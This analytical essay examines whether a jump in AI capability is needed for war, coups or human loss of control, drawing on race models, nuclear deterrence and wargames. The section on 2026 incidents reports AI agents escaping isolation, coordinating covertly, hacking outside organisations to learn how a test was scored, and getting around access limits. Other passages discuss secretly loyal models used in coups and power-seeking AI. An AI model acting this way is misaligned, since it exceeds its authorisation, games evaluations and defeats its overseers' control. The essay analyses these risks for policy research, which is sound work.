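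Finding submarines is also easier than sinking them all. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum post, notes that the attacker has to destroy every target simultaneously. To be confident of hitting submarines, the attacker might have to spread its warheads over large areas of ocean. That would be especially hard for China, which has only about 600 warheads. An American lead in AI would therefore threaten China's deterrent more than a Chinese lead would threaten America's.

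The attacker may also have more than one nuclear-armed rival. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. By that definition, the United States would not have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disarm China but not Russia.

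Rendall and colleagues raise a more basic objection to Fearon's confidence, which is that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon had already argued in 2025 that if we may imagine any capability at all, no policy offers protection. He conceded that deterrence would fail if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders or nuclear commanders. His countermeasures look strong against AI that speeds up familiar kinds of military research, but they are less reassuring against AI far beyond human understanding.

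#### What if leaders only believe it?

A state could change its rivals' behaviour merely by seeming close to a disarming strike. Pimpale expects rivals to build more weapons and rely more on launching them at the first warning of an attack. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed its deterrent was about to become useless. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about mutual fear during a crisis.

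Such fears could cause a war, but they would give the leader lasting dominance only if its rivals gave in to a bluff and never found out.

### Which conditions would make a jump sufficient?

A jump would probably be sufficient for one state to dominate its rivals if all of these conditions also held:

- the resulting lead lasts longer than its owner needs to build the necessary weapons;
- rivals cannot steal the models, obtain enough chips to catch up, or stop the project by sabotage;
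- the leader can neutralise every rival's nuclear weapons, and trusts its own estimates enough to act or make a credible threat;
- the leader keeps control of its AI, wants to dominate, and goes on preventing its rivals from recovering.

The last condition matters because an actor in the lead does not always use its advantage. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States did not try to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb by force, though it also lacked the means to be confident of success.

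The chance that all these conditions hold depends on whether they have a common cause. If each of the first three has an even chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is one in eight. But AI that could design and build weapons within weeks might also protect itself from theft and find submarines. If all three depended on the same breakthrough, the chance would be one in two. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Fearon is about this. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome most obstacles, while Fearon thinks some will remain however intelligent the AI is.

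### Taking power inside a country

Nuclear deterrence does little to prevent a coup, since a government cannot credibly threaten to bomb its own capital. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Fearon summarises in a footnote to his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI projects could create an AI workforce loyal only to them, perhaps secretly, which might control armies of robots and drones.

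In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems had been driving the tanks, the plotters would have needed far fewer people to obey them.

The capability gap that matters depends on who the plotters are. A president whose army and police already use AI may need no lead over anyone, as long as the systems obey the president personally instead of the law. No capability jump is necessary in that case, because the army could have adopted the systems gradually over many years.

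The leaders of an AI company would be more likely to need a lead over their own government than over foreign companies. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their new systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. If capability doubled every month and a company kept its best model to itself for four months, that model would be 16 times as capable as the released models its government relied on. This could happen even if American and Chinese companies were level. A company that had secretly made its models loyal to its leaders might not need that lead, because the government could have the same model and still be unable to trust it.

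Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Slow adoption offers some protection against coups too, but Chan and colleagues warn that AI might also help a small group persuade key decision-makers, which would not require robots.

A jump would be sufficient for a seizure of power if it gave a power-seeking group AI that could replace or overpower everyone who might resist, and if nobody with comparable AI could detect and stop the plot in time. This might require a much smaller lead than defeating a foreign nuclear power would. If the plotters also gained control of their country's nuclear weapons, Fearon's argument would apply to them, and other countries might find them as hard to remove by force as Kim Jong Un.

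## Can humans lose control of AI without a gap between developers?

People who use AI to seize power need AI that obeys them. If AI obeys nobody, whether anyone can still supervise it matters more than which company has the best model. The developer gap is the difference between one developer's best AI and another's. The oversight gap is the difference between what AI systems can do and what the people responsible for them can check and correct.

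Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, have equally capable AI. In January, each company's staff can check everything its AI does. Each AI's output then doubles every four months, while the staff can check no more than before. After a year, each AI produces eight times as much, and the staff can check only an eighth of it. The oversight gap has grown all year even though neither company has pulled ahead of the other.

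A jump can widen both the gap between developers and the gap between what an AI produces and what people can check. If Alpha finds a method that quadruples its AI's output overnight, it pulls ahead of Beta, and its staff can check only a quarter as large a share of the AI's work as before. If Beta copies the method a month later, the gap between developers closes and it becomes harder for one to dominate the others, but the danger of losing control can spread, because two companies now have AI that they cannot fully supervise.

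### Why a larger lead can make a race safer

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, a larger gap between developers makes disaster less likely. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

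A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and that team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures hostility and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by g. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower has two options:

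- It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety level to just below s − g, which is worth almost s − g.

The follower is tempted to overtake if

s − g > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > g/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of g/e, the highest that does not tempt the follower to overtake, or 1 (full safety) if g/e is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − g/e in the first case and zero in the second.

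| Lead (g) | Hostility (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

This is the reverse of the claim that a gap between developers triggers disaster, and it supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a large lead gives the leading developer time to work on safety. Cutting hostility to a quarter helps as much as quadrupling the lead.

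But even in this model, a jump by the follower can be dangerous. If the leader is 0.8 ahead and the follower jumps by 0.6, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises from 20 to 80 percent. After DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman promised to bring some releases forward. This is the kind of hurry the model predicts, although an earlier release is not necessarily less safe.

Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk. Suppose hostility is 1 and each of two teams has a random capability between 0 and 1. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give an average chance of disaster of 50 percent if neither team knows any team's capability, even its own, and 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. Sarah Kreps recommends openness between rivals, but this could make developers less careful if it showed them how close the race was.

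#### What the result depends on

The model assumes that more capable AI is no harder to control. Suppose instead that the lead of 0.8 came from a jump to AI so unfamiliar that precautions worked only a fifth as well. If the teams' choices stayed the same, the leader's chance of success would fall from 80 to 16 percent, which is lower than the 20 percent chance for a leader only 0.2 ahead.

Hostility is also fixed in the model, but a growing lead might make rivals more afraid of each other. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.5 and this raised hostility (e) from 0.25 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The model includes the danger that developers will hurry, but it leaves out theft, sabotage and the danger that a jump will produce AI they don't understand. It also assumes that the leader knows how far ahead it is and would rather use its lead to improve safety than risk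 a disaster.

### The prize for coming first

RAND has published two formal models of the race to AGI. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries start level and each chooses between careful and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of coming first is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. A country whose rival is careful will therefore accelerate if

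(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 12. If c is 5, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 65 instead of the 70 they would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, neither country gains by accelerating first. But a country that expects the other to accelerate will accelerate too, because it then gets 50 instead of 38.

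Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the risk. If they disagree, the more optimistic one can start a race by itself. A country that puts c at 5 will accelerate, and a rival that puts it at 20 will expect this and accelerate as well.

In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any of them, and countries earn something from their AI while they wait. With c at 5 and a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in each round, careful development is stable only if it earns at least about 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 7 more. Countries that think AGI is close therefore find restraint harder.

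In the RAND model, the gap is a prize that neither country has won yet, and a bigger prize encourages both to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues found that a gap makes a race safer, but they start with one team already ahead, and a bigger lead lets that team slow down. Both effects could occur in the same race, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as also able to sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

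| | Abraham and colleagues | Root |
|---|---|---|
| What countries choose | Careful or accelerated development | Cooperation or sabotage, and in a later version preemptive strikes |
| Advantage of coming first | A larger payoff, A instead of B | Possible wonder weapons, which make the race less stable |
| Playing repeatedly | Can support restraint, especially if AGI is far off | Makes competition worse |
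| Shared risk | A fixed cost if either country accelerates | Grows over time and could lead to cooperation on nonproliferation |

In both models, countries are more likely to cooperate if they think the shared risk is large. Neither model can show whether loss of control requires a jump. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, so every version of their race ends in a jump. Their cost c also combines uncontrolled AI with misuse and great-power conflict, so a high c could mean that the race threatens war, loss of control or both.

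### Losing control without a jump

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to loss of control that needs neither a capability jump nor an AI that plots against anyone. People now influence economies and governments partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because economies and governments need them. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI does the work, less income goes to workers, and they lose influence as consumers too. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens.

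Competition makes this hard to resist, because a company that insists on close human supervision may lose business to one that lets AI make decisions faster. Companies that profit from replacing people can then use the money to influence laws and public opinion. People might remain wealthy through welfare payments or investments but have little say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities. All this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

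People could hand over one decision after another to AI while the gap between developers stayed near zero. Competition between closely matched developers would not prevent this, and might speed it up if none felt able to slow down.

#### When does AI still need people?

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models when people could still bargain with AI that doesn't care about them. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI has made these resources so productive that people need only 20 percent of them to live as well as they did before AI, and that this share is enough to keep them working. AI can then get up to 80 percent of its full output with human help. Both sides would gain from a deal if AI could produce only 50 percent of its full output without people, but if it could produce 90 percent, it would have no reason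 to give up 20 percent of the resources for their help.

This condition does not include how much more capable AI is than people. An AI can be far ahead of its overseers and still depend on them to build chips or maintain power stations. People may also have leverage through the damage they can do. If the AI needs no help from them, they must be able to destroy more than 20 percent of its output to deter it. Damage of 10 units is enough to deter an AI that produces 40, but not one that produces 400.

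Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that growing capability will remove both kinds of leverage, and new kinds of work could keep AI dependent on people. Being worse off than before AI is also a milder outcome than takeover. But the model contains no developers, so a gap between them is not necessary for people to lose their bargaining power.

#### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that strengthens the trend but leave out feedback that would weaken it, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do to them, sometimes long before it happens, and thinks this could cause major social conflict.

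Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that people may notice the problem but fail to coordinate because the institutions they would use to resist are also becoming less dependent on people. Neither side can point to a case in which AI has replaced most human work. In September 2026, OpenAI decided to pause much of its work on its most capable models after its agents broke their restrictions, which is a small example of the resistance Jedlička expects. But that pause followed visible incidents, and gradual disempowerment might not produce any alarming enough to prompt a similar response.

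If Jedlička is right, slow progress gives people time to organise, and a jump is dangerous partly because it takes that time away. Humans could still lose control without a jump, since organised resistance can fail.

### If several developers make the same mistake

AI could also take power abruptly after years of gradual, evenly matched progress. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explains that an AI system learns its goals during training, rather than simply being given them by its developers. It may learn a goal that fits the training examples but leads to different behaviour in other situations. Developers that use similar training methods could therefore end up with similar flaws.

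Suppose five developers are equally capable, and each has a 10 percent chance of building AI that tries to take power. If their failures are independent, there is about a 41 percent chance that at least one fails, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do. If their failures all depend on the same flaw, there is a 10 percent chance that all five fail.

Independent failures would happen more often but might be easier to contain. If one company lost control of its AI, the other four might still have equally capable AI to help stop it, and the rogue AI would probably need a capability jump to defeat them. If all five systems failed together, none could be trusted to help, and no jump would be necessary. Whether takeover requires a gap between developers therefore depends partly on how similar their mistakes are and whether the failed systems would cooperate or compete.

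### Could humans and AI go to war?

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He gives three reasons why the two sides might fail to make a deal:

- Each side may misjudge its chances, because AI's abilities are hard to measure and the two sides may interpret the same information differently.
- AI may become more powerful so quickly that neither side can trust a deal to last.
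- The two sides may be unable to agree on limits to the fighting, since AI may have no cities or civilians to protect in return for sparing ours.

Only the growth in AI's power involves a jump, and that jump is relative to humans. Goldstein expects some abilities to appear suddenly as developers steadily add data and computing power, and this could happen at every developer at about the same time. He suggests limiting how quickly capabilities increase. That would help with the commitment problem, but humans and AI could still misjudge each other or fail to agree on limits.

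Goldstein's analysis excludes AI that is much stronger than humans, because bargaining theory explains little about conflicts in which one side can easily overpower the other. A very large jump could therefore make a war between humans and AI less likely and a takeover more likely.

His argument also requires AI systems to act together. He describes how they might pool money or organise strikes, but thinks they would not need their own government to fight a civil war.

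### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents have already coordinated without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

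At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access and that other agents had probed US government websites.

These incidents involved two developers with closely matched models, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that either had to be ahead of the other for its agents to break the rules. A gap between developers is therefore not necessary for AI to act without authorisation. Other companies may have had similar incidents without noticing or disclosing them.

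None of these incidents was a takeover. The agents seem to have had limited aims, and there is no public evidence that they gained lasting control over anything important or prevented their developers from stopping them. The incidents only weakly support the claim that AI could take over. AI that never broke its limits or coordinated would be unlikely to take power, but AI that does both may still be far too weak or may not try.

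### Would a jump leave enough time to correct a failure?

A sudden jump in capability could prevent people from correcting a failure they could otherwise have fixed. Rendall and colleagues point out that societies might adapt if superintelligence developed slowly, but might not have time to in an intelligence explosion.

The incidents suggest how long it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its earliest incidents about three months after they happened. If developers need three months to notice and correct a flaw, and capability doubles every four months, their AI will be about 1.7 times as capable by the time they finish. If capability doubles every month, their AI will be eight times as capable, and the correction may no longer work.

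A more capable model may also break more rules. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. This is some evidence that greater capability can make AI harder to control, but two models are too few to separate the effect of capability from differences in training.

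Extra time helps only if developers learn something from it. Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need advanced AI systems, both to study and to help with their work, an argument that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss. If so, years of slow progress with weak models might teach researchers little about controlling strong ones. A jump would give them a strong model, but perhaps not enough time to study it before developers build the next one.

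The gap between developers affects how long the leader can pause without losing its lead. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. If capability doubled every week and a rival kept working, the rival's AI would become four times as capable during such a pause. A company with a month's lead could stop for two weeks and still be ahead, but one with a two-day lead would fall behind.

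## How are possible triggers identified and tested in advance?

Analysts try to learn what sets off a war or a takeover before one happens. They list possible triggers and ask officials, experts and AI models to act them out.

Many lists of possible triggers start from the causes of past wars, such as the hope of a quick victory. Brookings suggests that AI could revive this hope by seeming to offer a fast way to cut off or kill an enemy's leaders. Other lists start from where AI would enter a government's decisions. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers changes in how states perceive the balance of power, planners who rely on advice from software they can't inspect, and autonomous weapons that act too fast for leaders to signal restraint.

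Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and colleagues at RAND considered six ways AI could lead to war and judged each one separately. This is sensible because a list alone reflects only what its writers could imagine, and a capability jump may be the most vivid item on it without being the most likely.

### Triggers that need no jump

| Possible trigger | How a capability jump could make it more dangerous |
|---|---|
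| A Chinese blockade of Taiwan | One side may believe its position will only get worse |
| A cyberattack blamed on the wrong state | Better AI may do more damage before anyone traces it |
| Interference with a rival's military AI | The rival may have come to depend on the AI |
| AI agents breaking into a foreign network | A new model may behave in ways its developer has not seen |
| A false report of a breakthrough | Earlier real breakthroughs make the report believable |

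All of these could happen while American and Chinese AI were equally capable. OpenAI needed a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If those agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, China might have accused the United States of an attack that the US government knew nothing about.

Attacks on military AI would raise similar problems. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, examines how they could affect escalation, trust and attribution, and notes that little earlier research covered them. A commander whose warning system suddenly fails may not know whether it has a fault or an enemy has disabled it before a strike.

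Beliefs can also be a trigger. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger says the AI race leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding because it is all about expectations for the future. He also mentions "self-induced fears" about what AGI will do.

Some items on these lists are better described as conditions than triggers. For example, robots might make leaders readier to use force because fewer of their own soldiers would die. The RAND dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) calls the effect unclear. If it exists, it would probably build up over years as armies bought more robots, and a separate crisis would still have to start the war.

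### RAND's exercises

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND staff played the US president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage in time to choose a response. They thought the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing.

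*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a different scenario, which begins with a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. The players mainly needed to find out who or what was attacking. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is AI-aided biological weapons, and the players' proposals include closer monitoring of proliferation and earlier warning of outbreaks.

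*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in the exercises had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the simulated crisis.

These exercises help find missing plans and powers. They provide much less evidence about what causes a crisis, because players respond to one that the designers have already started. If four groups all struggle to identify a rogue AI, that suggests governments would struggle too, but it isn't evidence of how likely AI is to go rogue.

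The Two Moonshots exercise bears more directly on capability gaps. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The players' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI.

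This fits the bargaining model, in which expectations about the future drive preventive attacks. But the players brought their own beliefs to the game. People who favour aggressive policies in general may also be quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage, in which case the belief did not cause the aggression. Researchers could test this by randomly giving half the players an intelligence briefing that predicts such an advantage and the other half a briefing that doesn't.

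RAND's Breakwater game comes closest to addressing preventive attack. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes it as a way to study when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, and how their beliefs about the pace of progress affect the risks they take. The game is new, and RAND calls the results of the early plays "initial observations and hypotheses". Its predecessor, Tsunami, covers the broader question of how national leaders might handle AGI amid economic, military and cultural problems (*Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, RAND, 2025).

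### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives while AI advances over several rounds. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the companies usually race each other, and that they stress safety when talking to governments but often give it less priority internally. In some games, governments that think they are falling behind use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI.

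At least some players found a preventive attack attractive, according to facilitators' recollections of 43 games over four years. The facilitators said only that this happened "sometimes", so its frequency is unknown. They also recalled that teams often reached the most transformative AI at about the same time, so no single winner took everything. Players' fear of a decisive lead was therefore often mistaken, at least under the game's rules.

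Those rules matter a great deal because they determine how quickly research pays off, how easily spies can steal it and what an attack achieves. If the designers make data centres easy to destroy, players will destroy more of them. The designers can also build in the attitudes of a country's leaders. In one version of another game, the AI Futures tabletop exercise, China regards both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. This is a reasonable way to explore what China could do, but any Chinese hostility to an American lead in the game is then partly an assumption.

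In formal models of AI races, the modeller also decides what each side wants, whereas human players in a game have some freedom to surprise its designer.

### When AI models play

Games with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as players. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) describes experiments in which Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution had five models act as strategic decision-makers.

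In each game that Schneider and her co-authors described in 2024, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for fourteen simulated days. The researchers started some games with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with no conflict. All five models tended to escalate, even in the games that started with no conflict.

The peaceful games make this a better test of triggers than most, because the models escalated in them without an invasion or a cyberattack. Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones might behave differently. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three more recent models, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the crises. No government has used a nuclear weapon in a real crisis since 1945, so the rate of war in such games is a poor guide to the real rate.

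Another experiment compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices. That sensitivity would be a problem for studying capability jumps, because a model might react more to the wording of the news of a jump than to the shift in power.

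An AI can also play one side of a game against humans. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played Washington. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Such an agent may draw on more information about past Chinese operations than most human stand-ins, but none of those operations was a response to a rival's superintelligence.

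Writers for War on the Rocks, a defence website, warn that AI players can carry biases from their design or training data and give false answers with high confidence. Running more games with the same model does not remove these errors, because the results still come from one model rather than many independent decision-makers.

AI may still be useful for finding triggers that people have overlooked. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues that AI is valuable for mapping plausible routes to escalation across millions of scenarios, not for predicting which one will happen. People can then test the most worrying routes.

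### What can forecasters add?

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some earlier event happens. A forecaster might say that the chance of war between the United States and China within two years is 4 percent if one of them makes a capability jump, and 1 percent if neither does. If the forecaster also puts the chance of a jump at 30 percent, the overall chance of war has to be

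0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%

Someone who gives these answers but puts the overall chance at 5 percent has made a mistake, so the method can expose inconsistent beliefs. It can't show that the jump causes the extra risk, because hostility between the two countries might explain both the jump and the war. Also, only one of the two forecasts can be checked, since the jump either happens or it doesn't.

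Forecasters can also help choose which events to watch. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 people with excellent forecasting records, and produced 75 questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions due to be answered by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. But this measures how much the forecasters expected to learn, and their expectations may be wrong.

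### If every game contains a jump

Wargames can show that a jump in AI capability affected the outcome only if some of the games are run without one. Suppose one country makes a sudden jump in every game, and three games out of ten end in war. The same players might have fought just as often without the jump, because they came expecting a war or because the scenario included a dispute over Taiwan.

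In *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS complained that claims about AI and instability rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and war games meant to give perspective, not to test strategies. CSIS varied the level of AI capability in its own crisis simulations and found no observable effect on players' strategies. This is some evidence against a strong effect of capability gaps, but a small set of games could easily miss a moderate one.

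A better experiment would assign games at random to three groups:

- In the first group, one country's AI makes a sudden jump.
- In the second, the same country makes the same total gain in small steps over the whole game.
- In the third, players receive a report of a jump that has not happened.

Comparing the sudden jump with the gradual gain tests whether suddenness matters, and comparing the real jump with the false report tests whether the capability itself matters or only the belief in it. Players in the third group need a way to tell the false report from a true one, so they should be able to investigate it by giving up something else in the game. Every group should hear the news a few turns before the expected jump so that players have a chance to attack preventively. A fourth group with no gain would show whether any lead matters, however slowly it develops.

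#### How many games?

Suppose the true war rate is 10 percent after a sudden jump and 2 percent after a gradual gain. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power) and no more than a 5 percent chance of seeing one that isn't there. The number of games needed in each group is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.10 − 0.02)² ≈ 134

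A more careful formula gives 138 games per group, so about 140 would be enough, or 420 across all groups. At the pace of the Societal Warfare games, seven in ten months, that would take about fifty years. Comparing every pair of groups without raising the overall risk of a false alarm would require about 180 games per group.

Smaller effects take many more games to detect. Telling a war rate of 3 percent from 2 percent would take about 3,800 games per group. Researchers could run fewer games if they scored how far each one escalates instead of counting wars. About 63 games per group would then be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. But a jump might raise these scores by making players threaten each other more, without making them more likely to fight.

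The calculation assumes that every game is independent. If the same twelve people play game after game, they learn each other's habits, and 140 games provide less information than 140 independent games would. War on the Rocks recommends repeating games with different players and limiting the influence of the referee's biases. In these experiments, the referee should also not know which result the researchers expect.

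#### Nobody dies in a war game

Random assignment would deal with confounding, so researchers could estimate the causal effect among players and calculate, or at least bound, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency within the game. Even if the experiment were perfect, these results might not apply to real governments.

A player who starts a nuclear war in a game doesn't risk losing a city, as a president would. A president would also have months of advice, rumours and public pressure, while a player has two hours. Players may also take risks near the end because they know when the game will stop, or because they find an attack more interesting than another round of talks.

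If players are equally reckless in every group, comparing the groups could still be informative even though the war rates are too high. But a capability jump might itself make players more reckless. The game could then end in war 10 percent of the time with a jump and 2 percent without one, even if the real rate were 1 percent in both cases. Playing for money or reputation might make people more careful, but no ethical experiment can reproduce the fear of nuclear war.

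Games may be better for testing some steps on the path to war than for testing the whole path. For example, intelligence analysts could judge whether a reported breakthrough is real, using their usual methods and facing real penalties for mistakes. If they believed most false reports, that would be useful evidence even if nobody trusted the game's estimate of how often war would follow.

### Stating a trigger before the event

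Someone who thinks a capability jump could trigger conflict or loss of control can write that claim down before the jump happens. The examples below use Epoch's index, on which seven points is about six months of progress at the recent pace. The thresholds are arbitrary, but anyone can check whether they have been crossed.

| | Preventive attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index | A developer's new model and its previous best on the same index |
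| Threshold | The leader rises at least 7 points above the previous year's trend within three months, and its lead grows | The new model scores at least 7 points above that developer's own trend |
| Time window | Two years | One year |
| Outcome | A physical or cyber attack by the other state stops a major AI data centre for a month | AI agents keep operating for a week after the developer tries to stop them |
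| Would count against it | Attacks are as common in similar periods without a jump | Such failures are as common after ordinary releases |

The claim also has to state exactly how to calculate the trend. With a threshold of seven points, OpenAI's o1 would count as a jump when measured against the trend for models without reasoning, but not when measured against the trend that started in April 2024. Someone who chose the trend afterwards could count o1 or leave it out, depending on what followed.

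The statement should also include the other conditions. For a preventive attack, these might be that the threatened government expects a lasting loss of power and thinks an attack would work.

Most serious versions of the claim that capability jumps trigger conflict are about probabilities, so one peaceful case won't refute them. Suppose the claim is that a jump raises the chance of an attack within two years from 2 to 20 percent. Someone who starts with 50 percent confidence in this claim, and then sees a jump followed by two years without an attack, should still have about 45 percent confidence.

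Checking for an earlier step can provide a stronger test. If the claim is right, the threatened government should show signs of alarm within six months, such as emergency spending on AI, new protection for its data centres or warnings to its rival. Suppose these signs have a 90 percent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false. If none appeared in that time, confidence in the claim would fall from 50 to about 12 percent, a year and a half before the two-year window closed.
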